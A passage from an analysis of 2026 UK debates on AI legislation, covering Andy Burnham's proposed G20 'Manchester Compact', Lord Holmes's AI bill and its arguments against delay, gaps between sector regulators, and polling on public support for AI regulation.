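On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other select committees. He read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The institute wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up their work, though it stressed its uncertainty about where this would lead. Burnham said humans had to remain in control and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

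Burnham's main proposal was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants members of the G20 group of large economies to agree. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI would draft technical standards for the G20 to discuss.

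Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles, which resembled the committee's own recommendations. But in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript he published, Byrne (2026) also asked whether the companies would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its work. Burnham replied that people in the industry were themselves worried by the pace and had told him that governments needed to intervene. That may well be true, but a company can want rules for everyone and still withhold its own evidence until a law requires disclosure.

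Business Quarter reported on 2 December that Burnham, asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first and gave no timetable. The cyber bill can include some further requirements, but he acknowledged that it does not deal fully with the wider problems of AI. Most of Holmes's bill concerns businesses that merely use AI, and existing law on data protection, equality and consumer rights would continue to apply to them.

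Burnham hopes to have the compact agreed at the G20 summit in November 2027. If the government waits for that agreement before legislating, a British bill would arrive more than three years after the King's Speech that first promised one, with a general election due by the summer of 2029. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start applying safeguards before the summit because the technology is moving so fast.

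## Holmes's case against waiting, and the replies

Starmer promised at the start of 2025 to "test and understand AI before we regulate it", which Parker (2025) quotes with some impatience in *Great (public) expectations*. Burnham now wants an international agreement first. Both have treated waiting as the careful choice. Holmes has argued that waiting also does harm, in a report of February 2025, a one-page briefing a year later, and a series of articles and Lords debates.

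### The harm AI already does

Holmes argues that AI is already harming people in ordinary situations, and that many of them cannot find out what happened or get it put right. If a law could prevent some of this harm, each year that Parliament waits leaves more people to suffer it.

Holmes's main evidence is his *8 Realities* report, which describes eight people, including a voter, a scam victim and a headteacher. Each is a composite "drawn from real situations". After each description, the report gives some facts about the problem and lists the clauses in his bill that could address it.

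Holmes's strongest example is the benefit claimant. He cites an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. Officials then investigated thousands of households a month for no good reason. He adds that the benefits department had tested its automated systems for unfair outcomes on only three characteristics: age, gender and pregnancy. The state harmed vulnerable people who had little chance of discovering the cause.

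The scam victim is a weaker case. An employee gets a call from someone who sounds like the boss and transfers £200,000 to a fraudster. Criminals have done this with cloned voices since at least 2019. Holmes says Britain lost £459.7 million in a year to scams that trick people into sending money, but he does not say how much of that involved AI. Fraud is already a crime, and a fraudster would ignore the labels that clause 5 requires. Holmes also writes that banks and social media platforms need standards for sharing data, but his bill contains none. Even without an AI law, the existing payments regulator had already made banks reimburse victims, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

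In another case, a young woman has waited 25 months for a liver. Since 2018 the national scheme has used a score to decide who is offered most livers from brain-dead donors. The score estimates how much each patient would benefit, partly from their age, and Holmes argues that this disadvantages younger patients. The ethical question is serious, but the score is a fairly traditional statistical model and may not count as AI under clause 7. Holmes also asks whether machine learning might make the matching fairer. The bill's remedies here are the clause 2 principles and public engagement, neither of which would move the patient up the list.

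In discussing the voter, Holmes also acknowledges research that found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled misinformation in Britain around the 2024 election and concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected the result. The remaining harm in his account is a loss of trust, for which he again proposes the Authority, the principles and public engagement.

Composite characters make a report readable, but they aren't real people, so nobody can check whether a law would have changed what happened to them. They also don't show how common each harm is. Ministers can also reply that existing law already covers much of this. In the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that Britain already regulates AI through the Online Safety Act and data protection law (Hansard, 2026).

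Holmes has a good answer to that. He told the same debate that young people were failing to get shortlisted "without even knowing that it is AI" that had rejected them. A right to complain is of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to complain about. This is a strong argument for making employers and public bodies disclose their use of AI to the people it affects, but a weaker one for Holmes's bill, whose labels are meant for customers.

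Baroness Harding, a fellow Conservative, made the case against delay better than the eight stories do. She compared AI with social media, where governments did nothing, a great deal of harm followed, and people then called for bans. On this view, early rules are valuable partly because they prevent worse rules later. However, Harding wanted a commission rather than a quick bill.

### Whether rules help or hinder innovation

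The economic argument is that businesses invest, and customers adopt new products, when they know the rules. Well-judged regulation makes the rules clear, so a country that delays it loses growth as well as protection. At a conference in London in May 2025, Holmes called the idea that a government must choose between the two "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*).

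Holmes's favourite example is Britain's financial technology sandbox. In *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a spring 2026 article for Computer Weekly, he measures its success by the "just under a hundred" jurisdictions that have copied it. In the June debate he also cited the regulation of telecoms some decades ago, which he called "a key enabler" of the British industry.

Both examples show that regulation need not stifle a new industry. The number of countries that copied the sandbox shows that regulators liked it, but not how much growth it produced. Both examples are also successes for specialist regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates finance, set up the sandbox under powers it already had, and the telecoms regulator of the 1980s oversaw telecoms. A minister could therefore use both examples to defend the government's approach.

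Lloyd accepted Holmes's premise. She told peers that regulation and growth were not a trade-off, and cited the government's sandbox bill as proof. So the argument is about which rules to have, and the critics have more to say about that.

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative (not the Lord Young of the 2024 debate), said more regulation was the last thing a growing sector needed. He argued that large companies can afford compliance departments but "scrappy upstarts" cannot. He said Britain ranked third in the world in AI and feared that heavy rules would make it lose that place. He particularly disliked the EU's AI Act, which he thought put safety too far ahead of liberty and innovation.

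The point about small firms applies directly to Holmes's bill. Holmes has said he wants a "small, perfectly formed" AI Authority, according to Verdict's *A small, perfectly formed UK AI authority*. That would limit the cost to the taxpayer, but small businesses would still have to pay for AI officers and audits. The comparison with the EU is less fair, because Holmes's bill has no list of banned uses and no approval process for high-risk systems.

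Speaking for the Conservative front bench, Lord Markham went further and called AI "a winner-takes-all world". He said Britain would be tying its own hands unless every country and terrorist group signed up to the same rules. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had made much the same argument in February 2025, when he told Europeans that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". This argument may justify lighter rules for the armed forces or the companies that build the most powerful models, but it has little bearing on whether an employer should check CV-ranking software for bias.

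Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, offered some evidence that new rules do not always drive big companies away. The day before the debate, Google had announced that it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide, after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. But these requirements, too, came from an existing regulator.

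The best support for Holmes comes from people who hesitate to use AI because they are unsure of the rules. His headteacher is one example, and some schools told the Department for Education that they had restricted teachers' and pupils' access to AI tools because of worries about data protection. Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, adds that most GPs in one study saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, that many police forces had held back from newer biometric tools because proper rules were lacking, and that major insurers were trying to exclude AI risks from company policies. Parker's institute campaigns for regulation, but these are plausible drawbacks of waiting. GPs and police forces may not need a single law, though, since separate rules for medicine and policing could give each what they want.

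Holmes never puts a figure on the cost of delay. The Computer Weekly article calls the lack of an AI bill an economic and social mistake and warns that "we legislate or we lose", but does not estimate the loss. The *8 Realities* report gives many figures for harms such as fraud, but Holmes does not estimate how much of that harm his bill would prevent. The government has not produced an estimate of the cost of delay either. When Baroness Uddin asked in June whether anyone had done a cost-benefit analysis of the fragmented approach, Lloyd did not answer.

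### Gaps between the regulators

Holmes has a stronger argument about how Britain regulates AI now. A person can encounter the same technology at work, at school, in hospital and in the benefits office. Different bodies with different powers oversee these places, some of them know little about AI, and some areas have no competent regulator. Holmes concludes that only a cross-sector law can give people what he repeatedly calls clarity, consistency and coherence.

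In February 2026, Holmes condensed his case against waiting into a one-page briefing, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*. It lists uneven oversight, principles that are still voluntary, and routes to redress that are limited or missing. It also notes that ministers have said they may need new laws on frontier AI, copyright, the AI Growth Lab and chatbots.

According to Holmes's website, the speakers at the launch mostly agreed with him. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that "wait-and-see" would turn into "whack-a-mole". Erin Young of the Institute of Directors said good governance gave companies direction rather than holding them back. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the AI Opportunities Action Plan the tech sector's "50-point laundry list". Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos wanted a declaration of digital rights, which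 Holmes's bill does not contain.

Better evidence came the next day, when three regulators appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. All three said AI was changing faster than regulation usually does. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would deal with much of the discrimination Holmes worries about, had had its budget frozen for more than a decade. This supports his claim that the regulators lack capacity, but it doesn't show that they need an AI Authority above them. Giving the commission more money might do more good.

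In July 2025 the minister Lord Vallance told the Lords that the existing regulators "are the experts" in their own fields, but conceded that they needed AI skills, according to Parallel Parliament. That December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and said the government would find the specific areas that needed rules.

Holmes thought this would produce a muddle. Hansard's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) records that in March 2026 he praised the proposed sandbox but asked why the government was going "Bill by Bill" when one law would be more coherent. Events over the rest of the year tended to support his view. Ministers put sandboxes in one bill, tried to deal with dangerous AI models through an amendment to another, and left copyright for later.

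The fullest argument over this came at the end of the June debate. Lloyd had finished her speech without explaining why Labour had dropped its promised legislation. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, noticed that seven minutes remained and asked her to use them. She replied that the government preferred to regulate AI at the point of use because it was a general-purpose technology, and regulators understood the risks to consumers, the particular uses of AI, and the balance between established firms and newcomers in their own sectors.

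Holmes then asked what happened in a domain with no competent regulator, and how people could expect consistent treatment without "a guiding mind". Lloyd answered only the part about consistency. She said that all regulation involved a balance and that consistency was not always "the most appropriate or first-order principle". For instance, an energy regulator has to think about cutting carbon emissions, so it may reasonably treat AI differently from a regulator whose main concern is protecting consumers.

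Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, had given a clearer example of why different uses of AI need different rules earlier in the debate, when she argued that AI in warfare needed its own approach. She described a US strike in March 2026 that hit a primary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people. She blamed a target database that nobody had updated, though people had at first blamed the AI. She said the system was making 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check. Rules written for recruiters and banks would not have addressed these failures.

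But Lloyd's answer about sector expertise doesn't help someone harmed in an area that no regulator covers. Holmes raised the matter again on 16 July, saying that a sector-by-sector approach would leave gaps in accountability and transparency. The minister replied that the government would "always look at" whether there were gaps and would act if it needed to, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Looking for gaps is one of the jobs Holmes would give his Authority, so by then he and the minister disagreed mainly about whether it should be somebody's legal duty.

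As a compromise, Harper had proposed a fairly short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of AI principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. This would give regulators a common starting point without creating a single AI regulator. In one respect it would be stronger than Holmes's bill, whose principles bind only the Authority, but it would not help in areas that have no regulator.

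Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, the former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator as well as a single set of principles. He thought the legal profession's problems with AI, such as confidentiality, bias and copyright, were "exactly the same" as everyone else's. Markham thought it impossible for one body to regulate AI in every field. That is a fair objection to Thomas's plan and to the one the Joint Committee on Human Rights published that September, but it is weaker against Holmes's plan, because his Authority would leave the other regulators in place and coordinate them.

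### What the public wants

Holmes also argues from opinion polls. He says that most people want AI regulated and will not fully trust or use it until it is, so a government that wants both democratic support and wide adoption should legislate. He relies on two figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% and 89%.

The 72% comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The institutes surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents were asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and could choose several answers. "Laws and regulations" was the most popular, at 72%, ahead of the ability to appeal against AI decisions, at 65%. Holmes used the figure in the Lords in November 2025 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence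 Legislation*, 2025).

The survey is a good one, with a random sample and a 62% response rate. The share of people giving this answer had also been 62% two years earlier, though the institute cautions against reading too much into the rise because the two samples differed. But the question did not mention a new law, let alone one covering the whole economy, so someone who wanted the medicines regulator to be stricter about AI in hospitals could have given the same answer.

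The 89% comes from a later poll of 1,928 adults in late 2025. In his briefing, Holmes cites it as public support for "an independent regulator", and CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* adds that the regulator would have enforcement powers. But Parker reports that 89% said it was important that AI "is regulated independently". Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office are already independent regulators, so a person could agree with Parker's version and still prefer the government's approach to Holmes's.

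People's answers to polls about AI seem to depend a good deal on which trade-off the pollster offers them. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), by ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, found people almost evenly split between putting British technological leadership first (39%) and putting responsible development first (43%). In the Ada Lovelace Institute's own 2025 poll, only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

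The polls also show support for powers that Holmes's bill lacks, and a law based on these results would be much tougher than his. In the 2024 survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In late 2025, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they had proved them safe. 78% wanted AISI or a similar body to have real powers, according to Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, for which YouGov collected the data in December 2025.

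They might also reasonably question how much people care, since hardly anyone had signed the petition for Holmes's bill. Saying yes to a pollster takes less effort than looking up a private member's bill, and many voters who favour regulation in principle will have no view on how Parliament should design it.

Still, ministers cannot easily dismiss the polls, because they have made public trust part of their own plan. Kyle said in January 2025 that a "fearful public" had in the past failed to grasp what new science could offer, and that the government would not repeat the mistake. If wider use of AI depends on trust, then it matters for growth too that most people say laws would make them more comfortable, although this finding doesn't show which laws would earn that trust.

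### What the other peers asked for in June

Sixteen peers spoke in the June debate besides Holmes and Lloyd. Most wanted the government to do more, but they wanted different things.

Several peers thought both Holmes and the government were wrong not to focus on AI models before their release. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said the gravest risks arose when companies developed powerful models, before any sector regulator was involved. He cited Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from public release because of its dangerous capabilities, and said Britain could not rely on every company to do the same. The Bishop of Hereford also wanted safeguards during development. Baroness Alexander, another Labour peer, asked whether ministers would require tests of high-risk AI before its release. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who sits outside the parties, wanted a mandatory British version of a new American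 scheme for vetting models.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, wanted Parliament to make AISI an independent statutory body that could also advise on whether an AI system was safe to use in Britain. He said AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, but that a future government could close it overnight because it was merely a unit within a department. Lord Young of Acton thought Mythos showed that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously, since Anthropic had submitted the model for testing without a law requiring it to. He preferred common rules with trading partners, starting with the United States.

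Others focused more on how to make a law than on what it should contain. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, suggested that a cross-party committee of both Houses examine a draft bill of the kind Holmes wanted. Harding's model was the Warnock committee, which considered human fertilisation and embryology in the 1980s. It is widely admired, and the rules that followed have lasted. But the committee began work in 1982, and Parliament did not pass the resulting Act until 1990. That was slower than the Online Safety Act, which Harper had just complained took seven years.

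Lloyd praised AISI, which she said had tested more than 30 models, and promised it the funding it needed. She did not say whether the government would put AISI on a statutory footing or set up a commission, and she gave no date for the consultation on AI legislation.
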